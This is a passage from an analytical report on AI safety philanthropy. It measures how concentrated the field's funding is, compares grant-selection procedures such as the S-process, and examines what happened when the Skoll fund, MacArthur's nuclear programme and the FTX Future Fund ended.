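| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 1,852 | 100% |

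Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 was 409 ÷ 566.2, or 72 per cent. That figure is easy to understand but doesn't show how the remaining money is divided. If two funders each pay half, a field is more concentrated than if one pays half and fifty others pay 1 per cent each, but the largest share is 50 per cent in both cases.

The Herfindahl index takes every funder into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

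H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share, written as a fraction, and n is the number of funders. H is 1 with a single funder and 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, with ten equal funders. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. Of the two fields just described, the one with two equal funders has an H of 0.5 and the other has an H of 0.255.

For 2025, Coefficient Giving's share adds 0.722², or 0.522, to H. Longview adds 0.011 and the six smaller funders together add 0.008, so H is about 0.54. Dividing 1 by H shows that the field, which had eight active funders, was as concentrated as one with 1.85 funders of equal size.

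In the 2026 forecasts, the largest funder's share is 54 per cent and the index is 0.33, equivalent to three equal funders. The field would also be less vulnerable to Coefficient Giving leaving, because the other funders would have to give 2.2 times as much to make up for its absence, compared with 3.6 times as much in 2025.

### How the answer changes with the data

The way Manifund built the table may explain part of this improvement. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than the $1 billion listed, while some other funders' figures are closer to maximums. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million, and Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, based partly on grants of more than $130 million that the foundation was finalising in June and had not listed by November. The 2025 column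 also has no figure for Astralis, which paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

Funding forecasts in this field have also often been too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main 2026 round to total $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63 million.

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives a separate estimate for 2025, based on a survey of organisations that direct donations on effective altruist principles. It covers all catastrophic risks, including AI. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion, around half of it ($500 million) to catastrophic risks. The other organisations together also moved about $1 billion, but about 10 per cent of it ($100 million) went to these risks. Coefficient Giving therefore provided about 83 per cent of the $600 million total. Macroscopic and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund did not report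 their giving to Moore. Adding Manifund's figures for them would lower Coefficient Giving's share to about 78 per cent.

| Data | Largest funder's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund, 2025 | 72% | 0.54 |
| The same, with Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million | 69% | 0.50 |
| Moore, 2025, all catastrophic risks | 83% | About 0.7 |
| Manifund, 2026 forecasts | 54% | 0.33 |
| The same, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 0.42 |
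| 2026 forecasts, with one year's worth of the Redwood and Epoch grants | 52% | 0.31 |

The second row differs from the first because Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. Public lists also change over time. The broader fund's total fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff moved some grants to another year or category. Double counting has little effect on the shares because the amounts that funders in the table give each other are small compared with Coefficient Giving's total.

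A bigger question is whether to count organisations or the people behind them. Manifund's table credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $29 million that Moskovitz supplied for its main 2026 round. But more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If the same mix applied to its AI grants, the couple's share of the 2025 total was about 58 per cent, compared with Coefficient Giving's 72 per cent. The couple's share measures how much money would be at risk if they lost their fortune, while Coefficient Giving's share measures how much could be affected if its staff misjudged which research was promising.

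All of these estimates put Coefficient Giving's share above half. The fall in its share between 2025 and 2026 is probably real, because large new funders have entered the field, but the size of the fall will be uncertain until those funders publish how much they paid.

### Beside climate, nuclear and biosecurity giving

Climate philanthropy is still much larger than AI safety funding. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1 per cent of all charitable giving worldwide. Manifund's total for AI safety in 2025 is 3 to 5 per cent of that sum. If the 2026 forecasts are right, AI safety funding that year will equal 10 to 16 per cent of the 2024 climate figure.

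Philanthropists give far less to work on nuclear issues than to either. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* reproduces the best yearly totals, which are old and come from a database of peace and security grants kept by the research organisation Candid. Annual funding rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018 and fell to $27.2 million in 2021. Some of the swings may reflect large multi-year grants, as in the AI data. The AI safety total for 2025 is about 20 times the 2021 nuclear total.

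Announcements since then suggest that nuclear funding is still modest. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded $8.2 million to 20 organisations, according to its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026). It also announced that a consortium of funders had awarded $5.4 million on the same day to 12 projects out of nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals in that round at more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8 per cent of them by value. That is some evidence that good nuclear projects lack money, although Longview helped to found the consortium and is seeking donors for its own nuclear fund.

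The Carnegie Corporation, now the largest remaining private funder of nuclear security, has spent more than $160 million on the subject over four decades, through more than 600 grants. Coefficient Giving promised Resolution about the same amount in one grant. A dollar bought much more in the 1980s, however, and Resolution may not receive the full sum.

Coefficient Giving's share of biosecurity philanthropy depends almost entirely on how broadly the field is defined. A researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy spent about 40 hours on the question and estimated that foundations give roughly $1 billion a year, with Wellcome and the Gates Foundation giving far more than the others. That total includes work on influenza and antibiotic resistance, and the researcher thought it could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Only about 4 per cent, or $40 million, seemed to go to the areas most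 relevant to extreme biological risks. Coefficient Giving's $30 million in 2024 would be 3 per cent of the $1 billion but as much as three-quarters of the $40 million.

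## How funders select grants

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the money for AI safety, so how a few dozen staff choose grants affects the whole field. They mostly look for grantees themselves. Other funders invite applications, give individuals budgets to distribute, or use software to combine several people's judgements.

### A programme officer's investigation

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant usually begins when a staff member, the investigator, spots a promising person or organisation. After a first conversation, the investigator writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they are interested, the investigator examines the plan, its risks and what the applicant would do with more or less money. This takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for a complicated grant. Senior staff then decide,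 usually within two weeks.

Legally, this decision is only a recommendation to Good Ventures or another partner that holds the money and does its own checks. But over 99.5 per cent of the grants that staff approve at this stage receive funding.

In the MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Application Process*, a programme officer first invites an applicant to draft a proposal that fits one of the foundation's strategies. Open Philanthropy instead had its own staff write the case for a grant, so that applicants would not have to tailor documents to each funder.

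In *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016), Toner argued for keeping the number of decision-makers small, because a grant that depends on specialist knowledge is hard to approve if many people have to understand it first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had a "50/40/10 rule" for each programme officer. Senior staff had to agree with the case for at least 50 per cent of an officer's grantmaking. Another 40 per cent could go to grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The last 10 per cent needed only basic checks, so an officer with $20 million could spend $2 million on projects that senior colleagues did not find convincing.

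### Faster approvals and Project Tailwind

In 2026 Coefficient Giving went further, shortening its investigations and requiring active sign-off on a typical grant from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved $10 million for the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Staff had little need to check his mathematical ability, but they might have needed to look more closely at whether he could run an institute. Coefficient Giving chose this example itself and gave no average time, so most applicants will probably wait longer.

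Staff also try to create organisations they think should exist. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), launched in September, calls for founders of ambitious AI safety projects and lists projects that staff want to fund. According to Manifund, funding ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a large organisation. Coefficient Giving thinks many suitable founders currently work at frontier AI companies.

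When a funder's staff think of a project and recruit its founder, they can fill gaps that ordinary applications leave, because an organisation that doesn't exist yet can't apply for a grant. This approach also gives staff more say over what researchers study. When the grant comes up for renewal, the same staff may be judging a project they started, which makes it harder for them to admit a mistake.

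### Open calls

In an open call, the funder describes the work it wants and anyone eligible can apply. Some calls have two stages, so that most applicants only have to write something short. In its call for AI governance work, Coefficient Giving first asked for expressions of interest. The British government's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for its Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, or about one applicant in 13.

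An initiative housed at Manifund ran a smaller round, with $1 million to give, and received 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received grants averaging about $30,000.

Unsuccessful applicants do much of the work in a selection process. If each of the roughly 740 teams that UK AISI turned down spent one working day on its application, that adds up to about three years of full-time work. The New Shape Prize had the same drawback on a larger scale.

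### Budgets for individuals

Regranting can be much faster. Manifund lets donors give money to named regrantors, who make their own decisions in public, sometimes within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 "Speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants between its main rounds.

Lightcone Commons, the new shared platform, has a similar scheme that rewards good choices. A "direct grantor" might give a project $10,000 straight away. If the project receives money in the next full round, the $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Grantors therefore run out of money unless later evaluators also like the projects they back.

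Quick and slow judgements of the same grant can differ greatly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that Speculators, who make the quick grants, had given out about $4.8 million, of which $850,000 exceeded what the slower full round later recommended for the same groups. More than half of the excess went to one laboratory at the Australian National University. It had received $480,000, while the round recommended $32,000, and nobody has shown which amount was better.

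### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process in its main rounds, where the S stands for "simulation". According to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the donors agree on four to twelve "recommenders", who read applications and discuss them over several meetings.

Recommenders draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do, rather than proposing a grant size. The first dollars usually do the most good. The software then takes the recommenders in turn, each time spending a little of one person's share of the budget where the next dollar would do the most good, according to that person's curves.

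Suppose two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, have $300,000 to divide between a laboratory, a think tank and a film. The donor gives each of them half, and the software moves $50,000 at a time. They score the first, second and third $50,000 for each applicant like this:

| | Laboratory | Think tank | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10, 8, 6 | 7, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Omar | 2, 1, 0 | 6, 4, 2 | 9, 7, 5 |

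An applicant moves along both people's scores whenever either of them funds it. With Ruth first, the turns go as follows:

1. Ruth funds the laboratory (10).
2. Omar funds the film (9).
3. Ruth funds the laboratory again (8).
4. Omar funds the film again (7).
5. Ruth funds the think tank, because its first $50,000 scores 7 and the laboratory's third scores 6.
6. Omar funds the film a third time, because that scores 5 and the think tank's second $50,000 scores 4.

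The film gets $150,000, the laboratory $100,000 and the think tank $50,000. The film receives the most even though Ruth thinks it is worthless, and the think tank receives the least even though it is the only applicant that both of them rate highly. If the software had averaged their scores and spent the money on the highest ones, each applicant would have received $100,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends to support projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if others are not. In 2024 it recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, although two recommenders publicly objected. The fund also includes a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. The simulated recommender's share of the recommended money rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 16 per cent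 in 2026, so compromise candidates now have a somewhat better chance.

The order of turns matters in the example. If Omar had gone first, he would have paid for the think tank, and Ruth would have given the laboratory a third $50,000. Smaller steps reduce this effect, but a recommender can still gain by hiding their interest in a project that somebody else will fund. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), who has taken part in four of the fund's rounds, accepts that people can game the system a little but thinks others would notice. Under the rule Habryka describes, people who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Ruth and Omar would each pay $25,000 of the think tank's $50,000.

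Donors also draw curves to show how much they want to rely on each recommender. If the donor in the example moved $50,000 from Omar to Ruth, the film would drop to $100,000 and the laboratory would rise to $150,000. The donor can then adjust individual grants and makes the final decision.

The curves can also guide other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used them to work out how an extra $5 million or $15 million would be divided. SecureBio would get $780,000 from the smaller sum and $950,000 from the larger one, while METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would go from $220,000 to $1.2 million.

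### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

The method depends on recommenders drawing their curves carefully, which they struggled to do in 2026. Stein-Perlman, who took part in that year's round, wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that the organisers told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. One task was to glance at and score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. He thinks he read none in full. Another recommender at first drew curves that gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and changed them after Stein-Perlman objected.

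The company that runs the rounds replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and had divided up the work. Even so, 30 hours would allow only 36 minutes per proposal, with no time left for meetings. Mowshowitz agreed that the process was "under a lot of strain" but still thought well of it overall.

Applicants waited more than five months, from 22 April to 30 September. According to Manifund, some projects that evaluators wanted to fund got no grant through the round because the company declined to handle them.

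Lightcone Commons is partly an attempt to fix these faults. Its evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know, and applicants can be sure of consideration without first getting a quick grant. It had not published the results of its first round by 1 November 2026, so it is too early to say whether the new version works better.

### Is time scarcer than money?

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. By Manifund's count, 43 of its grant staff work on AI-focused teams, so an annual budget of $1 billion comes to about $23 million each. While recruiting in May 2026, the organisation argued that having one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars go unspent for another year. It had also closed one of its open calls so that staff could spend more time looking for founders.

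Coefficient Giving says it doesn't simply give more to groups it already trusts because some want money from other sources, some would use extra money less well than other grantees, and some are waiting for staff to look at them again. Of these reasons, only the last reflects a shortage of staff.

Other evidence suggests that money is still scarce in parts of the field. Mowshowitz would have been happy for his 2026 choices to receive "vastly more money" than the round had. In Manifund's $1 million round, reviewers endorsed nearly three times as many projects as the organisers could fund. Coefficient Giving said in September that it was hiring aggressively, but its careers page listed no vacancies by mid-October, perhaps because it had just filled them.

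Both claims can be true. Judging an application takes hours, while finding a founder and helping to start an organisation can take months. A funder with $1 billion that wants new organisations will run short of staff before money, while a small fund with many good applications will run short of money first.

### What each procedure does well

| Procedure | Speed | Cost | Openness to strangers | One person's error | Feedback after rejection |
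|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme officer | Usually 1–3 months | About 20 hours of the applicant's time | Low; staff find most grantees | One colleague must also approve | No general promise |
| Open call | About 3 months for Coefficient Giving's current calls | Many unpaid applications for each grant | High | Lower if several reviewers score each proposal | Often none |
| Individual regranting | Days or weeks | Little staff time | Varies; anyone can post a proposal on Manifund | High, but on small budgets | Varies |
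| S-process | Five months in 2026 | At least three recommender hours per grant | Anyone can apply, but over 95% of those evaluated first won a quick grant | One enthusiast is enough | Some, for groups that recommenders evaluated |

The estimate of three hours per grant assumes that 12 recommenders spent 30 hours each on the 115 grants of 2026. It leaves out the time of the company's ten staff and the extra hours that many recommenders gave. Manifund estimates that 75 Coefficient Giving staff work on AI, including support roles. Coefficient Giving made 232 grants from its two most relevant funds in 2025, or about three per person. These grants averaged $1.8 million, several times the S-process average, and staff do much besides choosing them. Lightcone Commons charges donors directly for the work, normally 5 per cent on top of each grant.

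The procedures also tend to lead to different mistakes. Suppose each judge recognises a good project half the time and wrongly likes a bad one a tenth of the time. If two judges must both approve, they fund 25 per cent of the good projects and 1 per cent of the bad ones. If approval from any one of six judges is enough, they fund 98 per cent of the good projects but also 47 per cent of the bad ones. A donor who believes in hits-based giving may accept that trade-off if the bad projects only waste money, but it is much less attractive if they can do harm.

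Real judges are not independent, so a panel differs less from a single person than these figures suggest. Judges talk to each other, and at least four of the 15 evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons have also been recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An applicant they misjudge may miss out on funding from both.

Rejected applicants seldom learn much about why they were turned down. *Request for proposals effective careers*, a 2026 call, said the funder expected too many applications to give individual feedback. This saves the funder time, but an applicant who doesn't know what was wrong may send the same flawed plan elsewhere.

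### No test against results

No funder appears to have tested its selection procedure against outcomes. Open Philanthropy at first expected to publish an in-depth review of how every grant performed, but it had changed its approach by 2018 (Davis, *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*). Coefficient Giving now requires no formal reports by default, and investigators typically ask grantees for updates every six months. These updates can help staff decide whether to renew a grant, but not whether an open call or a panel would have chosen better.

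The repayment scheme at Lightcone Commons comes closer, because grantors gain or lose depending on what happens later. But it rewards them for agreeing with the next set of evaluators, who may be wrong about the same things.

A proper test would put the same applications through two procedures, fund some of the borderline ones at random and compare the results a few years later. Manifund's $1 million round allows a rougher check at almost no cost. If all 33 winners were among the 91 projects that reviewers endorsed, another 58 were endorsed but not funded, and someone could check in 2028 which projects in each group had produced anything useful. The winners were probably stronger to begin with, and some of the others will have found money elsewhere, but none of these funders has published even this much evidence so far.

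## What happened when large funders left

No funder has tested its grants with a planned experiment, but three departures can serve as rough natural experiments. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one thing, such as a group's income, and researchers compare what happened before and after. The comparison is fair only if the funder left for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. If a foundation leaves because its grantees are failing, nobody can tell whether their later troubles come from losing the money or from problems they already had.

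The collapse of the FTX Future Fund comes closest to meeting this condition, because the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed for reasons unrelated to vaccines or AI safety. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security only partly meets it, and the closure of the Skoll Global Threats Fund barely does.

| | Skoll Global Threats Fund | MacArthur's nuclear programme | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
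| Before | $100 million over about eight years, for five threats | About $15 million a year, a third of the field's private money | $160 million awarded by September 2022 |
| Shock | Planned closure at the end of 2017 | Exit announced in 2021; programme over in 2024 | Bankruptcy in November 2022, without notice |
| After | Two programmes became separate bodies | Nearly half of ten core grantees found some new money | Unpaid grants, fear of repayment claims, emergency help from Open Philanthropy |

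### A fund that was meant to close

When Jeff Skoll's Global Threats Fund announced its first grants, its president, Larry Brilliant, described its $100 million as an initial budget for three to five years, covering advocacy and administration as well as grants. The money was not a permanent endowment. The fund planned to work on climate change, pandemics, water scarcity, the spread of nuclear weapons and conflict in the Middle East. It began with $1 million for the Ploughshares Fund and $200,000 for J Street, which campaigns for a two-state settlement between Israelis and Palestinians.

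The Skoll Global Threats Fund's money lasted until 2017. The Skoll Foundation's *Inside a Coordinated Response to COVID From a Billionaire* (2021) describes the closure as intentional. But in *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017), a review of the fund's closing report, the donor consultancy Giving Evidence reasoned that Skoll would presumably have paid for more years if the fund had been making progress on such important problems. Skoll later gave far more to pandemic work, however, so he was still interested in at least one of the five threats.

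The closing report admitted to mistakes. Staff had first looked for solutions common to all the threats, and only later decided to tackle each one separately. They had also shut the Middle East programme after a few years because it was unlikely to have a measurable effect soon. (The reviewer was a friend of the man who ran that programme, and his account of its closure differed from the fund's.)

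Giving Evidence thought the remit was impossible because it required progress that was measurable and quick. Three years earlier, the fund's policy director, Bruce Lowry, had warned in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Bruce Lowry on November 5, 2014* (2014) that funders were unlikely to get obvious wins on nuclear security.

The pandemic programme became an organisation called Ending Pandemics, and the climate programme became the Climate Advocacy Lab. Peace and security work went back to the Skoll Foundation, the donor's main charity. Skoll had promised $50 million for pandemic work while the fund was still open, according to KFF's *Global Health Experts Call For Greater Focus On Implementation Science*, and he added $100 million after COVID-19 arrived. The University of Arizona's *$5M Skoll Foundation gift will help protect communities from future pandemics* reports that Ending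 Pandemics has since passed its tools and expertise to a public health college, with $5 million from the Skoll Foundation for an academy and a professorship.

The fund closed but its donor kept giving, so the two programmes with successors did not have to survive without him. The nuclear grants are also a poor test of dependence, because they were too small for their loss to stand out from the field's ordinary swings in funding. In 2014 they came to $1 million to $2 million a year, about 2 to 4 per cent of private giving to the field in that period. Total nuclear giving rose in 2018, the first year after the closure.

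### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

MacArthur mattered far more. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates its nuclear giving at about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32 per cent of the roughly $47 million from all private donors. MacArthur supported some of the largest organisations in the field and several that had few other major donors.

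By then, most of the money served MacArthur's ambitious goal of ending world production of the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that can be used in weapons, and eliminating existing stocks. MacArthur expected a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated global agreement by 2030. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) evaluated this plan for MacArthur in *Nuclear Challenges*, after the foundation had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million.

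The evaluators looked for a "line of sight", meaning evidence that progress so far made the later steps likely. Grantees had done well at the early steps, producing credible policy ideas, keeping unofficial talks going between rival countries, and contributing to a few national decisions. These included the closure of a plutonium reprocessing facility in South Carolina and American funding for research into whether naval submarines could run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons. But the evaluators saw no clear path from these gains to a stable treaty system by 2025, and no evidence of a path to a global agreement. The United States had meanwhile withdrawn from the Iran nuclear deal and two arms control treaties with Russia.

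Gienapp and colleagues suggested that progress may have been limited by hostile politics, too little data to show the grants' effects, and gaps in the foundation's reasoning about how early results would lead to later ones. They also listed opportunities for further work. MacArthur chose to leave, though it could reasonably have lowered its goal and continued to pay for the talks. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* says that it left because "Big Bet" programmes are time-limited by design and this one would not meet its goals in time. Still, the foundation ended the programme earlier than it had first planned.

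The decision was therefore partly based on results, though the evaluators' doubts were mostly about the goal and the politics, and much less about the grantees' competence. This makes the exit a fair test of how losing a main donor affects organisations, but a poor test of how it affects nuclear policy, because the political conditions that discouraged MacArthur would have held the field back anyway.

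### The last grants and what followed

MacArthur spent a further $30 million on 52 final grants between 2021 and 2024. The largest part, $12.8 million, was unrestricted funding for ten "anchor" organisations that the rest of the field relied on. Another $5.5 million went to bringing new people into the field, $4.3 million to research that questioned nuclear deterrence, and $3.1 million to work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

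The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), based on interviews with 68 grantees, experts and funders, is the best evidence on the aftermath. Nearly half of the ten anchor organisations had found some replacement money. Most of the ten worried about sustaining their work, a couple thought they or the field were in crisis, and a couple felt confident. A few grantees in the programme for newcomers said women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of funding. If that was common, some of the $5.5 million paid for careers that the field later could not support.

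These interviews ended in July 2024, when MacArthur's last grants were still recent. They are also more informative about well-known institutions than about small ones, which may have struggled more. No comparable survey of grantees seems to have followed, so it is unclear how many of the ten have since cut staff. Toma had predicted with very high confidence a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but nobody has published the staff counts that would show whether it happened.

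The nuclear field's troubles began before MacArthur left. According to the yearly totals in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, private funding fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, while MacArthur was still making grants. Late reporting may exaggerate the fall in the last years. But N Square's *After Eight* reports that the field's five largest funders already thought it "small, siloed, and shrinking" when they set up a joint project in 2014.

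The MacArthur Foundation has been closing four big programmes within a few years, and it has helped grantees in each look for other donors. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets* reports that, according to grantees, the nuclear field was having the hardest time because it had so few other donors. This gives a little support to the idea that the number of remaining donors matters more than how considerately a funder leaves. But the nuclear programme was among the first to close, so grantees in other programmes may not yet have felt the full loss.

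### Did danger bring the money back?

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, less than a year after MacArthur announced its exit, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. China was expanding its arsenal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation. The field still did not recover quickly, which suggests that danger does not reliably attract donors.

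Longview Philanthropy started a nuclear programme and expected to give about $10 million a year. On that basis, Toma predicted that annual giving after 2023 would total $42 million, only $5 million less than before. In April 2025 the Carnegie Corporation announced a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge and the peace foundation PAX sapiens, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Longview's Carl Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on this as the moment the field was revitalised.

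The consortium started with $10.2 million for two years, or $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. Carnegie and Longview were already funding nuclear work, so the amount of new money was even smaller. Axios reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000 each, but Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists twelve grants, nine of them below that amount. The smallest was $190,000, for talks between China and the West.

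The Global Challenges Foundation joined in January 2026. Its *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* describes a second round that offers $50,000 to $1 million per project, with decisions due in late autumn or winter 2026.

A few donors have come forward, but there is no sign that giving has returned to its 2018 level. The response was also slow, with the consortium launching more than three years after the invasion. Concern about emerging technologies, rather than nuclear danger itself, may be the main reason for the new interest. Carnegie's programme officer told Axios that these technologies were complicating the nuclear threat, and the consortium wants expertise on how nuclear weapons interact with AI and space. Donors who already worry about AI have a reason to fund that work whether or not the older dangers are growing.

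### Nine months of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund began in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million (Fortune, 2022), more than Skoll's fund had spent in eight years. One $10 million grant went to HelixNano, a startup working on a universal COVID vaccine.

On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff announced the same day that they had resigned, according to a news summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Prosecutors accused FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

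Some grantees then never received the money they expected, while others feared having to repay it. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), a Reuters report, describes researchers at leading universities who had to do without grants they had been counting on. Another Bankman-Fried charity put on hold the payments it owed the investigative newsroom ProPublica in April 2023 and April 2024. ProPublica's leaders told staff that the work would continue with other resources, which a laboratory with one donor could not have promised.

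Other grantees had received their money but feared having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, a failed company can try to recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing, in this case from mid-August 2022. A separate rule covers gifts an insolvent company made in the two years before filing, which includes the Future Fund's whole existence. In early February 2023, FTX wrote to recipients of its payments, asking them to return the money by the end of the month. The letter did not mention the Future Fund by name, and at that point none of the fund's grantees had received a formal demand, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. FTX had until November 2024 to bring claims. Some academics tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to.

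Not knowing whether it will have to return a grant can hurt a grantee nearly as much as losing the money. A laboratory with $300,000 in the bank cannot safely hire anyone if it may have to give the money back.

Open Philanthropy responded within weeks by inviting applications from grantees who had not received all their money and from those who wanted to set their money aside for FTX's creditors. Only work on biosecurity, AI risk and building the effective altruism community qualified. Staff warned applicants not to assume they would get anything, so projects the Future Fund had already approved had to persuade a second funder. Some supporters tried to rescue grants through crowdfunding.

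Titles linked from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* show that it had also paused most new commitments in these areas and lifted the pause by the end of January 2023. A pause made sense because money had become scarcer and the remaining donor had reason to be more selective. But it meant that the shock also affected applicants who had never dealt with FTX.

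Funding for AI safety as a whole recovered. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025 alone were more than twice the $160 million that the Future Fund had awarded across all its causes. The recovery should be credited to timing rather than to the field's resilience. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and public and political interest in AI rose sharply. Without that coincidence, AI safety might have had less funding for years.

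The recovery also left the field more dependent on its largest funder, which supplied 72 per cent of AI safety money in 2025. The Future Fund might have grown into a second donor of similar size. Its failure may have discouraged other wealthy people from giving, since Bankman-Fried was the best-known donor in effective altruism. That harm came from the fraud, and an honest funder running out of money would not cause it. Nobody has published a count of how many Future Fund projects shrank, found new support or closed, although this would be the most useful evidence.

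### Reserves, tie-off grants and several donors

Grantees can protect themselves with savings. A group that spends $1 million a year and keeps $500,000 in reserve can run for six months if its only donor leaves. If the lost donor supplied 40 per cent of its income, the same reserve covers the $400,000 gap for 15 months. A reserve therefore helps most when a group also has other donors. However, savings that come from a failed donor may have to go back to its creditors, as the Future Fund's grantees discovered.

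Donors can also keep reserves. Founders Pledge runs a Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money for later use, and has said it might spend that money if a major funder left. After MacArthur announced its exit, the fund helped pay for Toma's study of the gap. Filling the gap would have been much harder, because a fund that could spend 4 per cent of its assets a year would need $125 million to cover a $5 million shortfall indefinitely.

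A tie-off grant is a final payment that gives a grantee time to adjust. MacArthur gave its ten anchor organisations an average of $1.28 million each, and they later replaced some of the lost money, which suggests that such grants help. The evidence is weak because there was no similar group that MacArthur left without warning, and the best-known institutions might have found new donors anyway. MacArthur's staff concluded that a foundation should plan a programme's end from the start, communicate it clearly and keep coordinating with the funders who stay.

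Toma is more willing to let groups close, and suggests that some nuclear groups should merge or shut down when a large donor leaves. In her view, a donor can keep an organisation on "philanthropic life-support" by being its only funder while giving it too little to do its job. Closures and mergers could be right for the field, though a departing foundation will struggle to judge which groups should survive, and those that are best at fundraising may outlast others that do better research.

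The nuclear consortium encourages joint support by making matching money available to proposals that win over more than one member, though each member decides for itself what to fund, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. Eleven of the twelve projects in the first round had at least two backers, and only Carnegie backed the other, a project to model ways of reducing nuclear dangers. Joint support makes a project less dependent on one member's continued interest, but nobody will know how well it works until a member leaves.

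Having several donors also protects a group less if they cut back at the same time. A group that relied on both the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy in November 2022 would have lost the first while the second was making few new commitments. Cooperation doesn't oblige funders to stay, either. Carnegie, MacArthur, Hewlett, Ploughshares and Skoll were the founding funders of N Square, the joint project of 2014. Within ten years, Skoll's fund had closed and MacArthur had left the field.

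## Do funders shape what researchers study?

Donors can influence what researchers study, as well as whether they can keep working. One organisation supplies more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, so its preferences could affect hundreds of careers even if no one takes money for a conclusion they don't believe. Established researchers may switch topics to win a grant, and researchers who have never had one may plan their work around what they think funders like. Funders may also pick people who already share their interests, or train newcomers who come to share them.

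### Four routes

| Route | How money changes the field | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | Researchers move to the subject of a grant | Winners' publications before and after the grant, compared with those of similar applicants who lost |
| Choosing people | Researchers who already work on the subject can stay and hire | Steady interests among individuals, but faster growth for the groups the funder prefers |
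| Training newcomers | Courses, fellowships and PhD places bring people in | More entrants than in similar fields or years without the money |
| Anticipation | Researchers guess what funders want | Changes in the work of people who received nothing, and accounts of projects they dropped |

Suppose ten people study existential risk, five of them working on AI and five on climate change. A funder supports only the AI researchers, and three of the climate researchers leave because they can't get funding. AI's share of the field rises from 50 to 71 per cent, although nobody has changed topic. A study that measured only whether individual researchers switched topics would find that funding had no effect.

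Anticipation is the hardest route to observe, because a paper that nobody dares to write leaves no trace in a database.

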